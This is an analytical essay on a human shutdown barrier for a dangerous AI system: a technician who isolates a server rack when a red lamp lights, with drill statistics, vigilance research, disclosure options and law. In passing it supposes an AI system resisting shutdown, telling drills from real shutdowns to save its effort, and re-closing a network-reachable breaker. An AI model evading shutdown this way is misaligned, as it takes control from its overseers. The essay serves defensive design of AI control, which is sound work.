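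Suppose a false request would convince the technician 30% of the time, and technicians forget to ring the number 20% of the time. If these were independent, the request would succeed 6% of the time. The true rate is probably higher, because a caller who can convince the technician can also make the check seem unnecessary. Managers can reduce this problem by insisting on the check for their own genuine calls, so that ringing back becomes routine and nobody takes offence.

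The technician should need confirmation only to leave the rack on. If switching it off also required confirmation, an attacker could prevent the shutdown by blocking the telephone line. If nobody answers, the technician isolates the rack.

A stricter rule would not let the technician waive the step. Nobody, including the head of the company, could cancel the step by phone or email. If the people responsible for the lamp lit it by mistake, they would have to turn it off themselves, with the controls they used to light it. The rule would also make false requests easier to recognise, because every request to wait would be either a mistake or an attack, and the technician could know this without knowing what the lamp is for.

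Some customers will lose work to false alarms under this rule, and the company has to accept those losses every time. Hofling's nurses had a clear rule against telephone orders, but it didn't work because doctors kept breaking it and resented anyone who didn't go along. If a manager talks the technician out of isolating the rack just once, even for a good reason, he has shown that the lamp's warning can be overruled.

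Technicians also need a way to report odd requests without being blamed, even if they have already done what the caller asked. Because people often comply despite their suspicions, some of the most useful reports will come from those who have just made a mistake. A technician who expects a reprimand may wait until morning to say "Someone rang about the lamp and I left it", when a report within ten minutes could have let the company send somebody else.

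There is some evidence that ordinary staff are good at this. Bethany and colleagues describe a 15-month experiment by Lain and colleagues with more than 14,000 people at one company, which found that employees could collectively detect phishing. Only a few of them need to spot an attack, as long as their reports quickly reach someone who can act. The person who receives the technician's report needs to know what the lamp is for, because anyone else would take a call about a faulty cooling sensor as a matter for the maintenance team.

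These defences make the cover story less believable, because few cooling alarms have their own telephone line or rules that stop the head of the company from overruling them. The company would do better to drop the story and say that the lamp is a safety measure whose purpose is confidential, rather than weaken the rules to keep the story believable.

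## How can one test whether the role still works?

The only direct test is to light the lamp and see whether somebody isolates the rack. A few drills will usually show whether the arrangement has stopped working altogether, but a company would need hundreds to show that technicians fail less than 1% of the time. Even then, the result would apply only to nights when conditions are similar to those in the drills.

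Waiting for something to go wrong is no substitute for a test. Customers would complain within days if the technician stopped replacing broken disks, but if the technician forgot what to do about the red lamp, nobody would notice until it came on. An observation is evidence that the role works only if it is more likely when the role works than when it doesn't. A night with the lamp off is equally likely whether or not the technician remembers what to do, so even a thousand such nights leave the company as uncertain as before.

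### Rare signals

People may also become worse at responding after a long silence. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked observers to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. Observers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

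Wolfe describes a similar experiment in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. Volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage, and missed about 20% of them when half the bags held a weapon and about 40% when 2% did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found the same effect in specialists who read mammograms. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the specialists missed 30% of the cancers at a real clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set with many more cancers.

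Detection can fall much further for very rare targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those appearing less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

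Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 29 publications and found that people are much more willing to answer "nothing there" when targets are rare, but not consistently worse at telling targets from clutter. The true effect may be smaller than their average, because small studies reported the largest effects and may have been more likely to be published. The effect was also larger when observers were told after every image whether they were right, which rarely happens in real searches. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute most misses to drifting attention.

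None of these percentages applies directly to the technician, because a red lamp on a rack door is far easier to see than a knife in a packed suitcase. But a lit lamp is much rarer than the targets in nearly all these studies, and a technician who has never seen one may quickly decide it means nothing. A louder or brighter signal would help a technician whose attention has drifted, but it might not convince one who expects a faulty sensor.

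How a task is described also affects how well people do it. Kunar and colleagues asked 40 untrained volunteers to look for rare cancers in mammograms. All of them knew what they were looking for, but half also read a passage stressing that the work could help save lives. That half missed fewer cancers, with no clear rise in false alarms. In another experiment, signing a pledge to do one's best reduced misses in a search for letters, but not in a search for cancers. A company could ask an uninformed technician to sign such a pledge without revealing anything, but the evidence that it would help is weak, because each group had only 20 people.

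### False threats in real luggage

Airports deal with rare threats by adding false ones. Their system, called threat image projection, works roughly like this:

1. The computer picks between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags and adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture on the screen.
2. The airport security officer, or screener, examines the picture and presses a button if something looks suspicious.
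3. The computer immediately shows whether the threat was a false one, and records a hit or a miss.
4. If it was false, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

Screeners know that the system is testing them, but they have to respond before they find out whether a particular threat is real.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, covers about 1.2 million of these inserted images at a European airport. The 728 screeners each saw more than 1,600 on average over four years. Those who detected more of the images were also more likely to catch real prohibited items that people tried to smuggle through the checkpoint in covert tests. An earlier study found this link in one dataset but not in another.

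Buser and colleagues also asked how many images it takes to judge one screener. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from luck. About 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that screeners missed more than a tenth of them on average. If a test has reliability $r$, a test $k$ times as long should have a reliability of

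$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If lamp drills behaved like inserted images, scores from 12 drills a year would have a reliability of only about 0.22, so nearly four-fifths of the variation between technicians' scores would be due to chance. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score affects anyone's job, a level that would take about 170 drills per technician. A company therefore shouldn't discipline or reward individual technicians based on a year's drills.

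False threats may also make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this with students who searched for rare letters. In one experiment, adding extra targets, each followed by feedback, raised the share of ordinary targets that students found from 68.0% to 75.6%. False alarms did not rise noticeably. The benefit seemed to come from making targets feel more common, not from the feedback alone.

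However, the benefit did not carry over to different targets. When students searched for both a T and an O but every added target was a T, they became better at finding Ts but not Os. This matters at airports, where some inserted images look unrealistic, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). It also matters for the lamp, because if the company always drills with a rack that happens to be hot, technicians may learn to respond to a lamp on a hot rack, while a real shutdown could involve a cool one.

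Inserted tests aren't always the best use of money. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with inserted tests did not detect more cancers than having two people screen each case.

### How many drills are enough?

Suppose a technician fails each drill with probability $p$, and the drills are independent. The chance of passing all $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, one sets this chance to 5% and solves for $p$:

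$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and drug researchers use it for side effects that nobody has seen in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

| Drills, all passed | Time needed at one a month | Failure rate could still be as high as |
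|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 year | 22% |
| 42 | 3.5 years | 7% |
| 60 | 5 years | 5% |
| 300 | 25 years | 1% |

A year without a failed drill is therefore weak evidence that the role still works. If the true failure rate were 7%, the rough estimate for an uninformed technician who is used to the lamp, the technician would still have a 42% chance of passing all 12 drills. With one failure, the company would need about 475 drills in total, or nearly 40 years of monthly ones, to show a rate below 1%.

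Drills are far better at exposing a role that has stopped working than at proving that one rarely fails. If the lamp's wire has broken or the whole shift ignores the lamp, the first drill will show it. If technicians fail half the time, five drills have a 97% chance of catching at least one failure. Because the worst failures are the easiest to find, a company should run some drills even if it could never prove a 1% failure rate.

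The arithmetic also holds only if someone would notice a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* examines how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before reporting none. In the data centre, someone must check that the technician both opened the breaker and pulled the cables, and did not move the rack's jobs elsewhere first. A power meter alone would record a success even if the technician had done only one of the two steps or had moved the jobs.

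### Can a company pool its staff?

A company with 25 technicians could drill each of them monthly, for 300 drills a year. If nobody failed, it could conclude that the average failure rate was probably below 1%. But a real shutdown would depend on whoever was on duty that night, and that person's failure rate could be higher than the average.

Suppose 24 of 25 technicians never fail and the other fails one time in five. The average failure rate is only 0.8%, and the unreliable technician has about a 7% chance of passing all 12 drills, which would leave the company with a perfect record and no sign of the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* found that people do differ in how well they find rare targets.

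Medicine has the same difficulty judging individuals. Burnside, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance*, examined an American mammography practice. One year of data was enough to show that individual doctors called back an acceptable share of patients, but there were too few cancers to show that the doctors detected enough of them.

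Pooling also assumes that the drills are independent, which is more plausible if the lamp is easy to see. *Errors in visual search* suggests that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random but tend to miss the same hard-to-see targets repeatedly. If a stack of boxes hides the lamp from one end of the aisle, everybody coming from that end will miss it, and three hundred drills with people coming from the other end would never reveal the problem.

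Drills on hot racks also won't show whether technicians fail much more often on unusual nights, when the rack is cool. Running some drills in awkward cases, such as a cool rack, a shift change or a customer on the phone, would be more useful than repeating the easy case many times.

### The Hawaii missile alert

Even a realistic drill can go wrong. On 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios in Hawaii carried a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. Wiley (2018) explained the events to the Federal Communications Commission, the American communications regulator, in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*.

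The state's emergency agency had been running missile drills without telling the warning officers in advance. That morning the night supervisor decided to hold one during the shift change because responding would be difficult then. The day supervisor thought the drill was only for the officers going home, so they were not in the right place to supervise.

At 8:05 the night supervisor telephoned the day officers, pretending to be from the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included "this is not a drill". One officer later reported hearing only the second phrase. At 8:07 this officer chose the live alert from a menu and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt. The other officers who heard the recording understood that it was an exercise. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same alert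 systems.

The officer refused to speak to the regulator's investigators, so Wiley could not be sure that the officer had believed the threat was real. The regulator's final report concluded that the officer had, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. If so, the officer did what the job required, within about two minutes. The agency had built a drill that was safe only if everyone realised it was a drill. Its software used the same screen and confirmation question for tests and live alerts, and nobody else had to approve the message.

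Wiley also criticised the unusual number of unannounced drills, which had increased the risk of an error. Other agencies normally schedule theirs. But a technician who expected a drill would probably watch the lamp all evening. A scheduled drill can therefore test whether the technician knows both steps and whether the breaker works, but not whether anyone would notice the lamp on a normal night.

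One advantage of testing an uninformed technician is that they will take every drill for a real cooling fault. If they respond correctly, a rack will be off for a while. The company can plan for this by letting customers' work finish first. It should also tell the people responsible for the AI system, who might otherwise mistake the drill for a real shutdown.

### When the signal is nearly always a drill

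The more serious error for the data centre would be to mistake a real signal for a drill. If the company drills monthly and a real shutdown happens once in five years, 60 of every 61 signals are drills. A technician who knew this could reasonably assume that any given lamp was a test. It is uncertain whether people stop responding for this reason. Becker and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since adding targets made their students more likely to find real ones.

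The answer probably depends on what happens between the signal and the response. Airport screeners can't find out that a threat is false until they have reported it. Likewise, the technician shouldn't be able to tell from the lamp, or from anything else, whether it's a drill or a shutdown until both steps are finished. The rule against canceling the step by phone has to cover drills too.

A technician who believes the cover story may not know that the company holds drills. Each drill on a cool rack would then look like more evidence of a broken sensor, and the drills meant to test the role would gradually lead the technician to ignore the signal. The company could avoid this by saying afterwards that the signal was a test of the isolation procedure, and whether the technician passed, which would be true and reveal nothing about AI.

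Ordinary drills also leave out anyone trying to stop the technician. The airports' covert tests are a better model. The company could light the lamp and have somebody call with a plausible reason to wait, to see whether the technician isolates the rack anyway. If ten technicians in a row refuse to wait, the true rate of giving in could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, and a more skilful caller might succeed where the first failed. An AI system that can tell drills from real shutdowns could also save its best attempt for a real one.

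### Checks between drills

Some parts of the barrier don't need a person. The company can test the lamp's wiring automatically every day, for example, and use the drills to test what people do.

The test should also compare the night shift's actual work with the written procedure. Technicians should walk through the steps at the rack rather than say what they would do, because nurses' answers to that kind of question were a poor guide to nurses' behavior in Hofling's study. The visit must happen during a normal night shift, or it may miss the shortcuts, as the inspections at Tokaimura did.

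The person making the comparison needs to know what the lamp is for, or they won't recognise moving the rack's jobs as a failure. Knowing this also lets them check whether the procedure still makes sense, since written rules can drift along with practice.

A change of staff or contractor calls for a separate check. A new contractor usually works from a list of duties, and someone looking for savings might remove the lamp from it because the building already has automatic cooling alarms. After each change, the barrier's owner should therefore trace the whole step, from the decision to light the lamp to the cables on the floor. This includes checking whether the new shift has the instruction, who covers the technician's breaks, and whether the breaker still feeds that rack, since an electrician may have moved the rack to another circuit. A drill in the new team's first week would then test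 the answers, because the old team's perfect record is very little evidence of how people who have never seen the lamp lit will respond.

### Testing people and AI together

A technician who finds a cool rack may ask an AI assistant what to do. Testing the technician and the assistant separately would not show what happens when they work together.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment that tested such a combination. In a simulation of remote monitoring, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged how likely patients were to need urgent care. Each assessed ten cases and rated their concern from 0 to 10, sometimes without AI help and sometimes with an AI prediction, AI notes pointing out relevant data, or both.

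Accurate AI predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, their performance fell by more than 100% on the researchers' measure. The notes made little difference, even when the data they pointed to didn't support the prediction. The participants had at least some clinical training and could see the patients' vital signs and lab results, but the prediction usually outweighed everything else on the screen.

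Kunar and colleagues describe a similar pattern in mammography. Software that marks suspicious areas helps people find rare cancers when it is accurate, but leads them to miss more cancers when it is wrong.

The Ohio State researchers recommend testing people with good, mediocre and poor AI advice. The company could do this during a lamp drill with three versions of an assistant. One tells the technician to isolate the rack, another gives a vague answer, and the third says that the sensor is faulty and the rack can stay on. The technician would probably find bad advice harder to reject than the nurses did, because the cover story supports it.

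Even an assistant that is neither broken nor hostile can give the bad advice. If the company's manuals describe the lamp as a cooling alarm, an assistant that has read them will probably tell the technician that a cool rack means a faulty sensor. That advice would correctly reflect the manuals, so the assistant could pass any accuracy test that used them as the answer key.

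## What should these people be told, and who answers when they fail?

A company should usually tell the technician what kind of harm the red lamp guards against, but withhold details of the AI system and the shutdown plan. If naming the harm would reveal too much, a true sentence such as "this is a safety shutdown and nobody may waive it" would help a good deal and reveal very little, whereas a cover story does badly on almost everything except secrecy.

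The law leaves most of this to the company. EU and US rules require employers to explain the purpose or dangers of some kinds of work, but none of the rules discussed here clearly covers the lamp.

### Five things a company could say

Suppose a card beside the breaker tells the technician what to do. The company could write it in five ways:

- **Cover story:** "The red lamp means a cooling fault. Open the breaker and pull the network cables."
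- **No reason:** "If the red lamp comes on, open the breaker and pull the network cables."
- **Safety step:** the same instruction, plus "This is a safety step."
- **Hazard without details:** the same instruction, plus "Software on this rack could seriously harm people if it keeps running. Do not move its work to another machine."
- **Full disclosure:** the technician also learns which AI system it is, what its developers fear, who decides to light the lamp, and what other barriers exist.

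| | Leakage | Care taken | Unforeseen cases | False requests | When the truth comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover story | Very low while people believe it | Fair | Poor | Poor | The company has lied |
| No reason | Low | Uncertain | Poor | Poor | Some resentment, but no lie |
| Safety step | Low | Probably good | Fair | Fair | The company told the truth, but not all of it |
| Hazard without details | Moderate | Probably good | Good | Good | Only details remain |
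| Full disclosure | High | Probably good | Good | Good, except against arguments about the AI | Nothing remains |

These ratings are judgements, because no experiment has compared all five. The care ratings have the most evidence behind them, but the differences in care may be small. In the cell-labelling experiment, telling people the purpose led them to do more work but didn't clearly make them more accurate.

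The choices differ more when the technician has reasons to delay. For example, the lamp might come on at 3 a.m. when the rack is cool and a customer's job on it needs another forty minutes. Someone who says he is the duty manager might call and ask the technician to wait.

With the cover story, everything points towards waiting, since forty minutes can't hurt a server that isn't hot.

A technician who is given no reason for the instruction is only slightly better off. The cool rack doesn't contradict anything they were told, but they can't tell how much the instruction matters, and a manager presumably can. They may also guess a reason. If the other lamps in the building signal heat, they will probably guess a cooling fault, which would mislead them just as a cover story from the company would.

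Telling the technician "This is a safety step" makes the customer's job seem less important, since somebody could get hurt. But the technician might think the danger is an electrical fault, feel reassured because the rack is cool, and move the job to nearby machines before opening the breaker.

A technician who knows that the software is the danger is no longer an unwitting link. They can see that the temperature is irrelevant and that the job may be part of the problem, and they can treat the manager's call as a reason for suspicion.

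Full disclosure adds little that would help the technician open the breaker that night. Knowing about the other barriers would, however, help an attacker who got the technician talking. It would also give a caller more arguments against opening the breaker, such as a claim that the company's researchers have just declared the system safe. People who maintain the lamp or supervise the shift need to know more, because they have to judge whether the whole arrangement still works.

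The company should also consider how much harm a leak could do. An AI system able to resist a shutdown can presumably guess that data centres have breakers and that people can open them. Knowing the shift rota, the lamp's wiring or the location of a backup would help it much more. Cryptographers design ciphers to stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about them except the key. A company can't fully meet that standard with a person, but a shutdown plan that would fail if the technician's card were published is too fragile even if the card stays secret.

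### What one sentence would add

Some companies will decide they can't mention dangerous software to a contractor. They could still write, "This is a safety shutdown and nobody may waive it."

The technician learns from the word "safety" that more is at stake than some servers, and from "shutdown" that the rack must be off, whatever its temperature. "Nobody may waive it" means that the duty manager can't make an exception if he rings. None of this mentions AI, and a data centre could have many other reasons for a safety shutdown, such as batteries or wiring.

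Suppose again that one night in ten brings a surprise, and that a technician with the cover story fails on half of those nights and on 2% of the others. The surprise is equally likely to be a cool rack, a request to wait, or a customer's job worth saving. The sentence might cut the failure rate to 10% for the first two surprises but leave it at 50% for the third, because it doesn't forbid moving the job. The overall failure rate would then fall from 6.8% to about 4.1%. Adding "Stop its work, do not transfer it" might cut the rate for the third surprise to 10% as well, which would lower the overall rate to 2.8%.

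These figures are invented, but they show why the extra instruction is worth including. But the instruction also gives people a hint that the problem is in the software, so a very secretive company might prefer to block transfers automatically and say nothing.

The word "safety" also becomes less effective as a warning if the company uses it for everything. A technician with forty "safety steps", mostly about lifting boxes and wearing the right shoes, may give the lamp no special attention.

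Annotators also need to know what their labels are for. The sentence "These labels train a filter that looks for real threats of violence" would explain this without naming the client.

### When should a machine do it instead?

If nobody may waive the rule, the technician has no decision to make, so a machine such as an interlock could do the job. An interlock physically prevents a dangerous state, like the switch that stops a microwave oven when somebody opens the door. In the data centre, a relay could open the breaker as soon as the shutdown signal arrives.

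Suppose the signal fails 0.5% of the time, an automatic breaker 1% and the technician 7%, all independently:

| Who or what isolates the rack | Chance that the rack stays on |
|---|---|
| Technician alone | 7.5% |
| Automatic breaker alone | 1.5% |
| Both, using the same signal | 0.6% |
| Both, each with a separate signal | 0.1% |

On these figures, the company should install the breaker and keep the technician as a backup with a separate signal. The technician is then needed only on the unusual nights when the automatic breaker fails. A technician who knows that the breaker normally opens by itself may see the lamp and assume that it has already opened. So automating the step makes it more important to explain the technician's role.

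Engineered barriers also have gaps. Iino (1999), in *Case 3*, notes that the slim equipment at Tokaimura, which protected workers whether or not they understood neutrons, also slowed the work. The workers used a wider tank instead, which was an exception to the safe design. A data centre would have a similar gap if jobs could move freely from a rack with an automatic breaker to one without.

The breaker must also be out of the AI system's reach. If staff can close it again over the network, the system may be able to as well. The people who service the breaker also need to know what it is for, or they may disconnect it as a nuisance.

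Some tasks still need a person, such as telling a veiled threat from a joke, which no switch can do reliably. If cutting the power could endanger someone, for instance because a hospital uses the system, a person should weigh that risk too. But that person should be an informed overseer who decides before the lamp comes on, because the technician isn't equipped to decide afterwards.

### What does the law require?

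The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it, and bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The *Article 26* page covers deployers, the organisations that use the system, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

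Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed both duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The amendment did not rewrite either article, but it lets the European Commission limit Article 14 for some products if another law protects people equally well. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

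These duties would probably not reach the technician. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses that make a system high-risk. A system could be very hard to shut down without having any high-risk use. Even for a high-risk system, the articles protect the quality of oversight by the people assigned to oversee it, and the technician isn't one of them.

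Article 14 could still matter indirectly. If the official overseer's "stop" button only lights a lamp, the company may have to show that the button lets the overseer interrupt the system. That would be harder if the person who sees the lamp thinks it isn't urgent.

Article 26 also requires employers to tell workers when they will be subject to a high-risk system at work. This would cover a technician whose shifts the system allocates, but not one who only switches off its rack, because the system isn't being used on that technician.

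Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, already applies. As amended, it requires companies to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff and others who deal with the operation and use of AI on their behalf, but not to guarantee any particular level. It might cover the technician, if isolating a rack counts as dealing with the system's operation, but a general course on AI would probably satisfy it even if the course never mentioned the lamp.

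American medical-device rules are closer to the idea that workers should know what their work is for. Until this year, they required manufacturers to make staff aware of the defects that could result from doing their jobs badly (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). Someone sealing sterile pouches, for example, would have to learn that a weak seal could let bacteria in.

A new version took effect on 2 February 2026, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). It drops that wording and relies on an international standard, ISO 13485. The relevant clause, quoted in Greenlight Guru's *Understanding ISO 13485 Training and Competency Requirements*, requires staff to be aware of the "relevance and importance of their activities". This is vaguer than the old rule. Telling staff "Your work is important for patient safety" might satisfy it, though a sensible manufacturer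 would still tell them about the bacteria.

The rule covers makers of finished medical devices, and eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024) expressly excludes those who make only components, so it would not apply to an ordinary data centre. Even if a device maker rented the rack, the data centre would probably count only as a supplier. FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) says manufacturers must evaluate and monitor their suppliers according to risk. That gives the manufacturer a reason to ask how the technician is trained, but not a duty to tell the technician anything.

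US rules on dangerous chemicals are more direct. OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, says in its *Hazard Communication Guidelines for Compliance* that employees have "both a need and a right to know" which chemicals they are exposed to and what the hazards are. Employers must train workers when they start a job and whenever a new hazard appears, according to the US Forest Service's *Hazard Communications*. The Texas Department of Insurance says workers must also learn how to spot hazardous chemicals and whom to contact with a problem.

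The technician would have these rights over battery acid or a toxic coolant, but not over software. The rules are still a useful model. *The OSHA Hazard Communication Standard (HCS)*, ILPI's copy of the version in force since July 2024, often lets a manufacturer withhold a chemical's exact identity as a trade secret, but still requires it to disclose the chemical's dangerous properties and effects. An AI company could likewise keep details of its system secret while disclosing the system's dangers.

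Another American rule covers cutting power to equipment, and locking and tagging it, during maintenance. It requires workers to learn the "purpose and function" of the energy control programme, according to *Control of Hazardous Energy Lockout Tagout Summary* (2019). This could well apply to a technician who services racks. But the programme's purpose is to protect workers from electricity and other energy, so an employer could explain it fully without mentioning the AI system.

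The chemical and maintenance rules protect workers from harm, and the device rule protects patients from a company's product. None of them covers the technician, because a failure would mostly harm outsiders and the data centre doesn't make medical devices.

A court might still find the company negligent if it left the technician uninformed and someone came to harm. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, describes a test that American courts often use, the Learned Hand formula. A party is negligent if

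$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of a precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm and $L$ the size of the loss. Htin thinks the formula works badly for people who oversee opaque AI models, because nobody can say how much effort a reasonable overseer should make.

The formula is easier to apply to the lamp, since the precaution is a sentence on a card. In the earlier example, the sentence reduced the failure rate by about 2.7 percentage points. If a real shutdown happens once in five years and a failed one costs $10 million, that reduction would save a little over $50,000 a year on average. Under the formula, the company should have used the sentence if it costs less than that, including any harm from leaks.

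### Who takes the blame?

When an automated system fails, the nearest human can end up taking the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues warn in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) that when this happens, a faulty system may stay in use.

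Htin gives the example of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin argues that people predictably lose focus when they have to watch a machine that nearly always works.

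The safety driver at least knew that the job was to watch the road. A technician with a cover story would have a much better excuse, but might never get to use it, because they wouldn't know that anything had been kept from them. The log would show that the technician left a "cooling alarm" unanswered for forty minutes. An investigator who didn't know the real purpose would see carelessness, and anyone at the company who did know would have a motive to keep quiet.

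Chiodo and colleagues sort such failures by whether they arise in the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person or outside pressures. They suspect that people who can only stop a system are especially likely to tire, or to lack the courage or authority to stop it. They also warn that this arrangement can hide faults in the workflow. If the technician gives in to the duty manager, it may look like a lack of courage, even though the company never gave the technician the authority to refuse.

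Technicians can also be blamed whichever way they act. Htin describes social workers who are blamed for ignoring an algorithm if they override it before a tragedy, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it. Likewise, a technician could get in trouble for cutting off a customer after a false alarm, or for waiting after a real one. The company should promise in writing not to discipline anyone for isolating the rack when the lamp is on.

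Managers or employers sometimes take the blame for what workers did. Iino reports that after the Tokaimura accident, several managers, including the plant manager, went on trial, and JCO closed all its operations there. Iino says the workers changed the process on their own, but still calls the accident a problem of poor management. After the freezer incident at Rensselaer, the university sued the cleaning company instead of the cleaner. The reason may have been money more than fairness, since few cleaners could pay $1 million.

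These cases are too few and too different to show who usually gets the blame, but they suggest that it depends partly on what an inquiry can find out. At Tokaimura, investigators could see that the company had rewritten its procedures and trained its workers poorly. If a company keeps a private record of what it told the technician and why, a later inquiry can more easily trace responsibility to the people who designed the role.

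Telling the technician about the hazard also makes it fairer to hold them responsible. A technician who knows the software could hurt people and leaves it on for a bribe deserves more blame than one who was deceived. Some people might therefore prefer not to know, but they should be able to make that choice themselves.

### Is it fair to rely on someone who never agreed?

The technician agreed to look after server racks, and the company never told them that they are also part of its plan to contain a dangerous AI system. They may become a target for manipulation or bribery. If the shutdown fails, they may have to live with having been the last person who could have stopped the system. Someone who knew this might have asked for more pay, better support or a different job.

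A natural reply is that people often work without knowing how their work will be used. A machinist may make a valve without knowing whether it will go into a brewery or a fire engine. Nobody thinks the machinist has been wronged if it goes into a fire engine, even though lives then depend on it. A company could hardly employ anyone if each worker had to approve every later use of their work.

This is a good reply to the claim that workers must always know the full purpose, but it works less well for the technician. The machinist's employer usually has no reason to lie and would probably answer if asked, and other people will inspect the valve before anyone depends on it. The technician may be the last check, faces risks that come with the hidden purpose, and would get a false answer if they asked about it.

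The reply is therefore a stronger argument for leaving out details than for telling a cover story, and it doesn't justify hiding a risk to the technician, such as the chance that somebody will try to threaten or bribe them.

People can consent to not knowing something. Patients in blinded trials do this, and workers on the Manhattan Project at least knew there was a secret. A company could ask for similar consent when it hires the technician: "This job includes a safety duty. We can't tell you everything about it, and someone may try to talk you out of doing it. You can turn the duty down without losing the job."

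That offer only matters if the technician can actually refuse. A contractor who needs the work may doubt the promise, so the company should have somebody else ready to take over. It would need a backup anyway for nights when the technician is ill.
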